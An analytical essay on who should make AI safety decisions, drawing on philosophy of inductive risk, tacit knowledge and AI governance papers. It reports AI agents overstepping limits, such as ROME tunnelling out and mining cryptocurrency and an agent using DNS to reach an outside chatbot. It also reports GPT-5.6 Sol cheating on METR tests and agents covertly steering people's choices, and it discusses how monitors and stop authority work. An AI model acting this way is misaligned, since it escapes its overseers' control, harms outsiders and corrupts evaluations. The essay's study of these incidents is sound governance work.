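# Who should decide technical safety questions for AI systems: engineers, organisations or central bodies

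## Which decisions are at stake and who could take them

A choice about building, testing, monitoring, releasing or stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a technical safety decision if it changes the chance or size of harm. Throughout a system's life, companies decide what it may connect to while it learns, which tests it has to pass, what should set off an alarm, and who may use it and for what. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about who should have the authority to make these decisions. Some would give it to the engineers who work on the system, because they know it best. Others would give it to the organisation that employs the engineers and is responsible for the result. A third group would give it to a regulator, a ministry or an international agency with authority over all developers, because the harm may fall on people outside these companies.

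Most proposals mix these views, and people who argue about them often have different decisions in mind. An invented case helps separate the decisions. A company is training a coding agent, a language model that writes programs and runs them without a person approving each step. At 2 a.m., with one engineer on call, a monitor, which is a program that watches the training run, flags network requests to an address that no task required.

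*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first took this for an ordinary security problem, perhaps a badly configured server or a break-in, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. When the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a tunnel to a machine outside the company, a connection that can let an outsider get past the firewall. None of the agent's tasks included instructions to do any of this.

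### Training, evaluation, monitoring and release

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs score better on some measure. ROME was trained first on about 800 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code, text and recorded agent behaviour, then on selected worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks by itself, a program scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make successful behaviour more likely. Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Monitoring means watching what it does during training or use, mostly with other programs, some of which are AI models.

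Release means letting people use the model, and it can be limited to people inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and external deployment as making it available to the public or to private customers. Internal deployment matters because a flawed coding agent could be helping to build its own successor before any customer has seen it. By November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was reporting that Claude had written more than 90% of the code entering the company's codebase, a figure cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

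### From one alert to a rule for everyone

The engineer on call has to find out whether the requests come from a faulty monitor, a harmless software package or the agent itself. That takes situated knowledge, which comes from working on a particular system. Some of it may be tacit, meaning that the engineer can use it but can't fully put it into words. But engineers who work on a system can still fail to understand what they see. Engineers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 and understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls AI companies.

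Whether to pause the run is a separate decision, since the engineer may have to make it before the diagnosis is complete. A pause wastes expensive computing time if the alarm is false, but waiting gives the agent more time to act if the alarm is real. Pistillo and colleagues report an incident in which an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run took another 2.5 hours to end. These figures do not separate the time people spent working out what was happening from any time they spent looking for someone who could authorise a stop. That breakdown would be useful because better tools can speed up a slow diagnosis, but only a change in who may stop a run will shorten a wait for permission.

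Somebody also has to choose in advance how odd a request must be to trigger the alarm. Engineers can tune this threshold, but its effects reach far beyond their team. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week, and people read about 50 of them, after software has filtered and summarised the rest. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to read them all, though they would presumably speed up in an emergency. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a decision about staff and money, which the organisation controls. It is also a decision about how many missed incidents are tolerable, which involves accepting a risk as well as estimating it.

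After training, someone has to decide whether to release the agent and how much evidence that requires. At the large developers, senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make this decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most company safety frameworks set out a procedure for it, but few specify who is responsible for the remaining risk. A government could reserve this decision for itself, as governments commonly do with new medicines.

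Suppose the company releases the agent, and a hospital wants it to maintain the software that schedules operations. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the organisation that authorises such an action and bears the consequences should have final authority over it. Wang works at a company and uses the paper to promote a particular control scheme, so he or she has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument can be judged separately from the scheme. The maker of a model may know best how dangerous it is in general and still know nothing about the hospital's approval chain, contracts or legal duties. The argument is weakest where the danger lies in the model and the hospital has no way to see it, as with the habit that set off the alert. Wang partly accepts this, and would leave developers with strong authority over whether to release the most capable models. A defence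 ministry that wants the agent to write software for a weapon is in the hospital's position, except that it belongs to a government that may also regulate the developer.

Another question is whether everyone who trains such agents should follow a common rule. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which presents a system for training agents, describes a rule made for its own run. The coding agents had been fetching the reference source code instead of solving the task, so the team hid the project's version history and blocked outside connections except to approved services. A company could make the same rule standard for all its runs, and a regulator could impose it on every developer, with hardly any change in wording. Applying the rule more widely would protect more runs, but it would also restrict more runs that it doesn't fit, such as one that trains an agent to search the live web.

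### Levels of authority

Decisions in this case could be made at five levels. The first is the engineer or team working on the run. The second is the organisation that employs them, meaning its managers, safety staff and board. An organisation that trains the most capable general models is called a frontier developer. The third is the deployer, such as the hospital, which uses someone else's model in its own work. The fourth is an outside assessor, which tests the model or the developer's safety practices but is not part of the developer. Some assessors are embedded, meaning they work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this arrangement in September 2026. The fifth is a central body with authority over individual developers. In the United States, for example, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary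 of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI systems.

"Central" is a relative term, because an engineer on call sees head office as central while a regulator sees it as one of the local parties.

AI systems are also taking over some of the work below the engineer's level. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, divide research work into carrying it out, reviewing it, setting its direction and authorising consequential steps. They say software already does most of the first review, while people still set the broad direction and authorise the consequential steps. The engineer in the invented case, for example, sees only what a program has flagged.

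### What "deciding" can mean

Suppose the engineer wants to halt the run and the head of research wants it to continue. Who decides depends on which powers each holds. An engineer who can only advise can raise concerns but cannot halt the run. Outside assessors are mostly in the same position. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They contrast this with bank supervisors, who are not paid by the banks they supervise and can move from questions to warnings to orders. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in more formal review, but the gap they describe between access and authority is real.

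Approval authority is the power to give or withhold the consent an action needs before it may go ahead. Stop authority is the power to halt an action that is under way or about to start, without anyone else's consent. If the holder of approval authority cannot be reached, a new run does not begin, but an agent that is already running carries on when the only person who can stop it is unavailable. A distant office can therefore hold approval authority if some delay is acceptable, whereas stop authority held at a distance may be exercised too late to be useful.

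Many people can hold stop authority at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the examples of a rocket launch, where every station has to report and one "no-go" stops the launch, and a Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord that halts the factory and nobody may punish them for it. They add that the number of stops is hard to interpret, since frequent stops may come from watchful people or from poor work earlier on.

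A person can also decide in advance by setting a rule. If the company's rule is to pause whenever an agent contacts an unlisted address, whoever wrote the rule has already made most of the decision, and the engineer only has to judge whether this request counts. Stock exchanges similarly set in advance the price movement that suspends trading. Any such rule still requires some judgement, because somebody must define the trigger and check that it has occurred.

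Someone must also hear appeals and decide whether a run may resume after the engineer has stopped it. For outside supervisors who can order a stop, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, together with a fast right of appeal. Such a limit makes it easier to trust people low in the hierarchy with the power to stop a run, since a mistake would delay the work by hours rather than months.

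### One decision, four steps

A single decision can be divided between levels. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, a paper on why companies survive when their managers do not own them, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the decision process into initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). Monitoring in this sense does not refer to software that watches a training run. They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

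Their argument starts from knowledge that is hard to pass on. In a complex organisation, many people at different levels hold such knowledge, so it is more efficient to let them propose and carry out decisions than to send everything they know to senior managers. But most of them bear little of the financial result and may serve themselves at the owners' expense, so other people should ratify and monitor their decisions. These people need not be at the top, because some of the knowledge needed for control is also spread through the organisation, and colleagues learn things about one another that senior managers don't know. Where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, as in many small firms, they can efficiently propose, ratify, carry out and monitor decisions themselves, provided that they also own the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes.

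That last condition fails for many safety decisions. Three founders who train a coding agent in a rented office may own the whole company, but if the agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the stranger bears much of the loss. The reason for separate approval then applies even to the smallest developer, and the person who gives it may have to come from outside. Fama and Jensen do not go this far. They analyse private organisations that rest on voluntary contracts, and they judge an arrangement by whether it survives competition. A company can survive competition while harming people who have no contract with it, so their theory supports separating the steps but offers little guidance on how much power a regulator should have.

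One possible arrangement for the invented case would be:

| Decision | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring of the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Engineer on call | None beforehand | Engineer on call | Organisation |
| Change the alarm threshold | Team | Organisation's safety staff | Team | Embedded assessor |
| Release the agent | Team | Organisation's senior staff; central body for the most capable models | Organisation | Outside assessor and central body |
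| Use it in a hospital | Hospital department | Hospital management | Hospital technical staff | Health regulator |
| Restrict network access for all developers | Developers and assessors | Central body | Each developer's team | Central body |

Stop authority is the power to pause a system without needing anyone to ratify the decision. The network rule is adopted centrally, but the decisions about how to make it work on an actual cluster of machines are local. Other allocations are just as possible. For example, the hospital's management could refuse any agent that an outside assessor had not tested.

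Someone listed in the ratification column may also have less control than that role implies. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, whoever frames a proposal can hold much of the power that formally belongs to the person who signs it, and software may increasingly do the framing.

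Whether safety decisions should be "centralised" or "distributed" is therefore several questions, and their answers can differ without contradiction. Someone may want every engineer to be able to halt a run and also want a government to approve the release of the most capable models. But the answers affect one another. If an engineer can stop a run alone but needs a ministry's permission to restart it, a false alarm may delay the work by weeks, and the next engineer who sees a strange request will have a reason to hesitate before stopping a run.

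## Whether a safety question can be purely technical

Engineers have their strongest claim to decide when a question has a factual answer, such as whether the agent or a faulty monitor caused the alert at 2 a.m. Whether the alert is serious enough to stop the run may not be a purely factual question. Philosophers of science have debated such questions since the 1950s, mostly about drugs and vaccines. They study inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence.

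### Accepting a claim or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their work without making ethical judgements. He reasoned that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, and that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be, he argued, depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

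Routine statistics involves the same judgement. A researcher who tests at the common 5% significance level will report an effect about one time in twenty when there is none, and the mathematics doesn't determine that 5% is the right level. Rudner argued that scientific reasoning requires this judgement, but he left open whether scientists notice themselves making it. He wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked themselves the question in that form.

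In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it probable that the batch contains no live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children, so no single verdict on the batch can be right for both. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user decide what to do.

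Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that reporting a probability of 1% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, which again requires judging the evidence good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, which also depended on a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

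An engineer who tells a manager "it's safe to continue" is doing what Rudner described, while one who says "there's a 1% chance that the agent is breaking into someone's network" is doing what Jeffrey recommended.

### The halting threshold in numbers

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is doing something harmful, *H* the size of the harm if the run continues, and *C* the loss from halting. Suppose that halting prevents all the harm. The average loss from continuing is then *p* × *H* and the loss from halting is *C*, so the run should stop when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Jeffrey relied on the same rule, which is to choose the action with the best average result.

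Suppose that halting a run means a loss of 1 unit. If the harm from continuing would be 1,000 units, the run should stop when the probability of harm is above 0.1%. If the harm would be 20 units, the threshold is 5%. An engineer then reports a probability of 1%. The expected loss from continuing is 10 units in the first case, so the run should stop, and 0.2 units in the second, so it should go on. Two managers who both trust the engineer's estimate can therefore disagree about what to do because they value the harm differently. Better measurement will settle their disagreement only if it moves the probability below 0.1% or above 5%.

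Besides the probability, engineers can supply rough figures for what an hour of idle machines costs and how many outside computers the agent could reach. They may also know that halting would come too late to prevent half the harm, which would double both thresholds. But to arrive at 1,000 rather than 20, somebody has to weigh the company's lost hours against a stranger's lost data, and knowing the training system well gives an engineer no special standing to do that. The rule itself also involves a choice, because it treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a larger chance of a proportionately smaller loss. Many people would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the disaster.

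### Judgements inside the estimate

So far this supports Jeffrey's view, since the engineer supplies *p* and others supply the ratio. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make choices with ethical consequences before they have a probability to report, so dividing the work at that point is too late.

Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the tumours it found in female rats' livers. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. For the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Classing every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while classing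 them all as cancer risks needless expense. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this, since the higher doses left liver damage that the pathologists could recognise.

The same thing can happen with alerts. Engineers might base their probability on 1,000 earlier alerts of the same kind, of which 5 were certainly harmful and 60 were unclear. Counting only the certain cases gives 0.5%, and adding the unclear ones gives 6.5%. If the harm is 20 and the threshold is 5%, whoever classifies the unclear cases in effect decides whether to halt. If the harm is 1,000, the run should stop however the unclear cases are classified.

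MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, gives the best defence of Jeffrey's position. Analysts who are unsure which choice to make can run the analysis both ways and show how much the result changes. Decision-makers can then apply their values openly. Uncertainty about a probability needn't revive Rudner's argument, because analysts can include it in a single probability and say how much they expect to revise that figure. MacGillivray also asks what moral or political authority scientists have to weigh social consequences for everyone else. He notes that official rules already fix such choices in many fields. Any value judgement then belongs to the institution that writes the rules, which has more time and authority than an individual analyst.

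Running the analysis both ways works well for one or two doubtful choices, but ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible results, and somebody has to select the few that a manager will see. Some of the uncertainty is also hard to measure. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points to studies that take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for certain rare cancers, and nobody knows well how unreliable. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics have found faults in Rudner's argument but still concludes that people who advise governments can't avoid value judgements in practice.

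Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a result is never evidence for it. Her argument has little force when the chance of error is tiny or an error would harm nobody. It is therefore still sensible for engineers to aim for a neutral estimate, though a manager who receives one should ask which choices produced it.

### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol

Much can depend on one such choice, as a measurement from June 2026 shows. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

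The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
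|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer notes that under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks.

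Part of the choice was technical. Only someone who can follow what a model did can recognise that it read a hidden answer. The scoring also depends on a factual question, whether the model could have finished the task honestly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes it could not, while counting it as a success assumes it could, and neither assumption is likely to be right for every task. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Testers could close the loopholes and run those tasks again, which would probably narrow the gap.

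For now, the best way to count cheating in a model's score depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants to know how much work the model will do within the rules has good reason to count it as failure. Someone deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release has more reason to worry about a score that is too low. Choosing how to count cheating therefore means judging which mistake would be worse, and Douglas lists the decision to keep or discard data among the points where scientists make that judgement. A standing rule at least prevents testers from making the choice after they see the results, but a rule that worked for models that seldom cheat may give misleading scores for a model that cheats often.

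METR published all three estimates, much as MacGillivray would advise, but it also concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", the highest level of self-improvement ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR accepted the conclusion in Rudner's sense, without attaching a probability to it, and used a threshold that OpenAI had set. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published account. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

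### Who should say how much risk is acceptable

If the ratio of harm to cost isn't an engineering matter, someone other than engineers may have a better claim to set it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that regulators should in principle do so through democratically legitimate processes, as in other high-risk industries. In the meantime, it argues, developers implicitly set a level of acceptable risk through the safeguards they choose, and most outsiders can't tell what that level is. It asks developers to consult the public and regulators when setting this level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 0% for this because it found no evidence of such consultation.

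Other critics object to relying so heavily on technical experts. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger responded to the British government's hurried recruitment of AI specialists in 2023. They note that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women died in car crashes at much higher rates as a result. They also ask which technical expert can judge whether a harm to someone else is "significant".

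In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) makes a similar complaint about the United States. Congress set up a task force to study whether the government should provide computing power to AI researchers outside the big companies, and required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described the proposed service in detail but gave only two paragraphs to the problem the service was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt thinks the problem was mainly economic and, in most cases, not a serious barrier. He is a computer scientist himself and agrees that governments need more technical staff.

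In the seatbelt and task force cases, one group of experts lacked knowledge that another group had, so these cases support bringing in more kinds of expert. They give weaker support to handing the decision to voters or their representatives. The argument for that comes from Vallor and Luger's question about significant harm, which would remain open even if experts from every relevant discipline took part. An economist can estimate what a harm costs but has no more right than an engineer to decide that other people should bear it.

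People who favour technical experts answer that outsiders often can't see what is at stake in a threshold. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a government-run project to build human-level AI safer, without endorsing such a project. She would give a board of technical experts binding authority over training new models and expanding their permissions, while a separate team estimated the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Congress would grant the board its powers, so elected politicians would choose who decides but leave individual decisions to the experts.

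Douglas gives an example that supports this side. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimal. Hardly anyone outside the project could have thought of this danger or calculated its likelihood. She adds that ethical overseers would have to follow research at every stage to catch such dangers, and that scientists who resented them might think less about consequences themselves. Similarly, a minister who has never heard of scoring rules won't know to ask whether the 11-hour figure could have been 270 hours.

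This is a good reason to make experts responsible for finding dangers and explaining them. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. Bethe was skilled at calculating the chance of losing the atmosphere, but everyone on Earth had a stake in it. The number of decisions is a harder problem for democratic control, because a regulator can't rule on every borderline alert and the engineer on call can't wait for a ruling. But the regulator could set the ratio in advance, or state which kind of error it prefers, and leave engineers to apply that to each case.

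### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Estimating a risk means working out how likely a harm is and how large it would be, while accepting it means agreeing to go ahead with whatever risk remains after the safeguards. Armed forces formally separate the two by allowing only higher ranks to accept larger risks. If an engineer's answer switches from "continue" to "stop" when the stakes change but the evidence stays the same, the answer included a decision about acceptable risk. The phrase "not reliable enough", which matters in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, similarly combines a failure rate with a view about how much failure to tolerate.

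The distinction becomes less clear when estimators build caution into their figures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises erring on the side of safety where data are scarce, which is reasonable for whoever sets the threshold. But suppose an analyst who believes the chance of harm is 0.5% reports 1% to be safe, and a manager who would normally halt a run at 1.5% lowers the threshold to 0.8%, also to be safe. The run stops, although it would have continued with either precaution alone, and neither person knows that the other has added a margin.

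The distinction blurs again when a developer turns its view of acceptable risk into a technical test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards, in place of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. An engineer who reports that a model is below a threshold is relying on an earlier decision, by whoever set it, about how much risk to accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) aims to make that decision explicit by deriving thresholds for misuse from expected harm and marking which inputs have outside support and which are assumptions. The threshold for biological weapons still lacks a key input, expert estimates of how much a model would help at each stage of an attack. Until experts supply them, anyone who sets that threshold will be guessing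 at the risk as well as deciding how much of it to accept.

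## What people close to a system know, and why it is hard to pass on

An estimate of risk usually starts with someone who has watched the system. An engineer on call may have seen an alert ten times before and feel that this time is different, without being able to say why. People who want engineers to make safety decisions often appeal to this kind of knowledge. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have described several forms of it, and these forms support different conclusions about who should decide.

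### Kinds of practical knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In his words, "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells one of his examples, in which people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. A witness can build a likeness for the police from a stock of drawings of noses, mouths and hairlines, but only because the witness can tell which drawings match the remembered face. Polanyi also thought that people need tacit knowledge to apply explicit knowledge. For example, a rule to halt a run when traffic looks suspicious is only useful to someone who can recognise suspicious traffic.

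In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts are often easy to state, but they are hard to pass on to a planning office because there are a great many of them, they change constantly, and the statistics that reach the office lump together things whose differences matter. Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but he thought such knowledge was only a small part of what an economy needs.

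In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill people acquire by dealing with a changing environment. A harbour pilot, for example, takes over from a ship's captain near port because the pilot knows the local currents and sandbanks. Metis is tied to particular circumstances, like the knowledge Hayek described, and is partly tacit, like the knowledge Polanyi described. Scott used it to explain why ambitious state schemes went wrong, such as collective farming, where planners ignored what farmers knew.

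In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge according to why it stays tacit:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that anyone lacks it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A physicist can explain how a bicycle stays upright, but reading the explanation won't stop a beginner from falling off.
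- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Cycling in traffic requires it, because drivers' habits differ from city to city.

Better documents can help pass on relational knowledge, but somatic knowledge takes practice and collective knowledge takes time spent in the group. When an engineer says that a judgement is impossible to explain, the way to pass it on depends on which kind of knowledge is involved. An engineer's feel for a training run is probably a mixture of relational and collective knowledge, since the work involves little physical skill.

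### What written instructions leave out

In an earlier study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists trying to copy a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser worked at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc and ruin the even discharge that a laser needs. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He asked each for the names of others, then checked the list against grant applications, published papers and a survey of every physics department in the country, and found none that he had missed. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

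Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. A visit often wasn't enough, because the hosts didn't know which features of their own laser mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that physicists then thought insignificant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group tried to do this and failed. But another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

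Some scientists deliberately withheld information. Those in laboratories that saw each other as rivals would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and one told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins did not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. He mentioned a recent article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, which one American laboratory had decided to follow, though it first telephoned the authors to check that the measurements were correct.

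In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the craft. They drew on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of other countries' programmes.

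The designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said that the programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if a bomb's actual yield came within 25% of it. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, that one designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". New designers trained by working alongside senior colleagues, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to complete their training.

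The Soviet bomb project was close to a direct test of the claim. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. The Soviet team decided to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The team's leader said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But the Soviet Union also had to build an atomic industry in those years, so we can't tell from the delay how much know-how was missing from the diagram. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but still had no finished design by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a lack of skilled people.

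They also give reasons for caution. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and a threatened profession has an interest in describing its judgement as irreplaceable. The designers also worked on delicate modern weapons, whereas a large, simple bomb tolerates more error in its design. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Experts judged their design credible, but nobody built it, so the experiment showed little about the skills needed for manufacture.

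Skills can also outlast the practice that produced them. After the United States stopped full nuclear tests, its laboratories trained new scientists with simulations and smaller experiments. Senior managers still say that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Gusterson (2005) describes design teams who worried whether an ageing weapon would still work with a new glue.

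These studies are mostly about making things, while the dispute over safety decisions is about judging them. A regulator can decide whether a company may release a model without being able to train one. Judging a laser was easy because anyone could see whether it worked. Nobody can see that an AI model is safe just by looking at it, so judging its safety may require some of the skills used to build it. How many of those skills are needed is an open question that can't be answered from the history of lasers and bombs.

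### The argument for deciding on the spot

In Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, the starting point is that regulators always know less than the companies they oversee. Howell adds that decisions about an unfamiliar technology rely on intuition and tacit knowledge built up through experience. She concludes that regulators need staff with that kind of experience. To reach the stronger conclusion that regulators and managers should leave decisions to the people closest to the system, one needs an argument like this:

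1. Whether an action is safe depends on the particulars of the system and the moment.
2. The people on the spot know those particulars.
3. They can't pass on much of this knowledge in time for someone else to decide.
4. Whoever has the knowledge that a decision requires should make it.

Therefore the people on the spot should decide.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to overlook. The argument is strongest for the alert at 2 a.m. Suppose the engineer knows that a colleague replaced a software package the previous afternoon, that the package normally contacts two addresses, and that this request went to a third. The head of research is asleep and would need half an hour to catch up. The agent could finish what it is doing before then, so the engineer should be able to stop the run.

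Safety often depends on particulars, but some safety questions depend mainly on general facts. If a common software package has a flaw that lets agents escape a restricted environment, a security researcher who has never seen the run may understand the danger better than the engineer who set it up. Other important particulars are outside the engineer's own system, such as whether three other companies had the same alert last month.

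Hayek wrote that the "man on the spot" can't decide only from knowledge of his immediate surroundings, and must also learn how his choices fit into the wider economy. He argued that people can learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why. Hayek's case for local decisions depends on this mechanism, and AI safety largely lacks an equivalent. An engineer working on an AI agent receives no such signal about trouble at other companies, or about how much a stranger would lose if the agent broke into a server. Somebody has to collect that information and send it to the engineer, through incident reports or common rules.

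The people who work directly with a system know its particulars, but they can still misunderstand it. Insiders at the laser laboratories were wrong about their own equipment, and one told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Howell makes a similar point about AI, where even insiders are still learning what their systems can do. The engineers who trained ROME, Alibaba's coding agent, at first took its behaviour for an ordinary security problem.

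Experience doesn't always correct such mistakes. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An engineer who dismisses 200 alerts and never hears of any harm may have learned to recognise harmless alerts, may have missed several harmful ones, or may have been lucky, and will feel equally confident in each case. Whole teams can grow used to a warning sign in this way, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

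Someone who knows one part of a system well may not know how the whole will behave. In the late 1980s, workers at American factories that made parts for nuclear weapons could see and touch nicks and scratches, but the factories reported these defects to the weapons laboratories, where designers judged whether each one would affect the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi were told that one laboratory handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon. Similarly, an engineer who understands a training cluster well may not know what the finished agent will have access to in a hospital.

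AI may also be reducing what people on the spot know, as software takes over more of the writing and reviewing of code. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after a few months of routine help from AI in looking for bowel growths, found fewer when they worked without it. In another study they cite, programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without. If an engineer mostly approves what an agent has written, being physically or organisationally close to the system is weaker evidence of understanding it.

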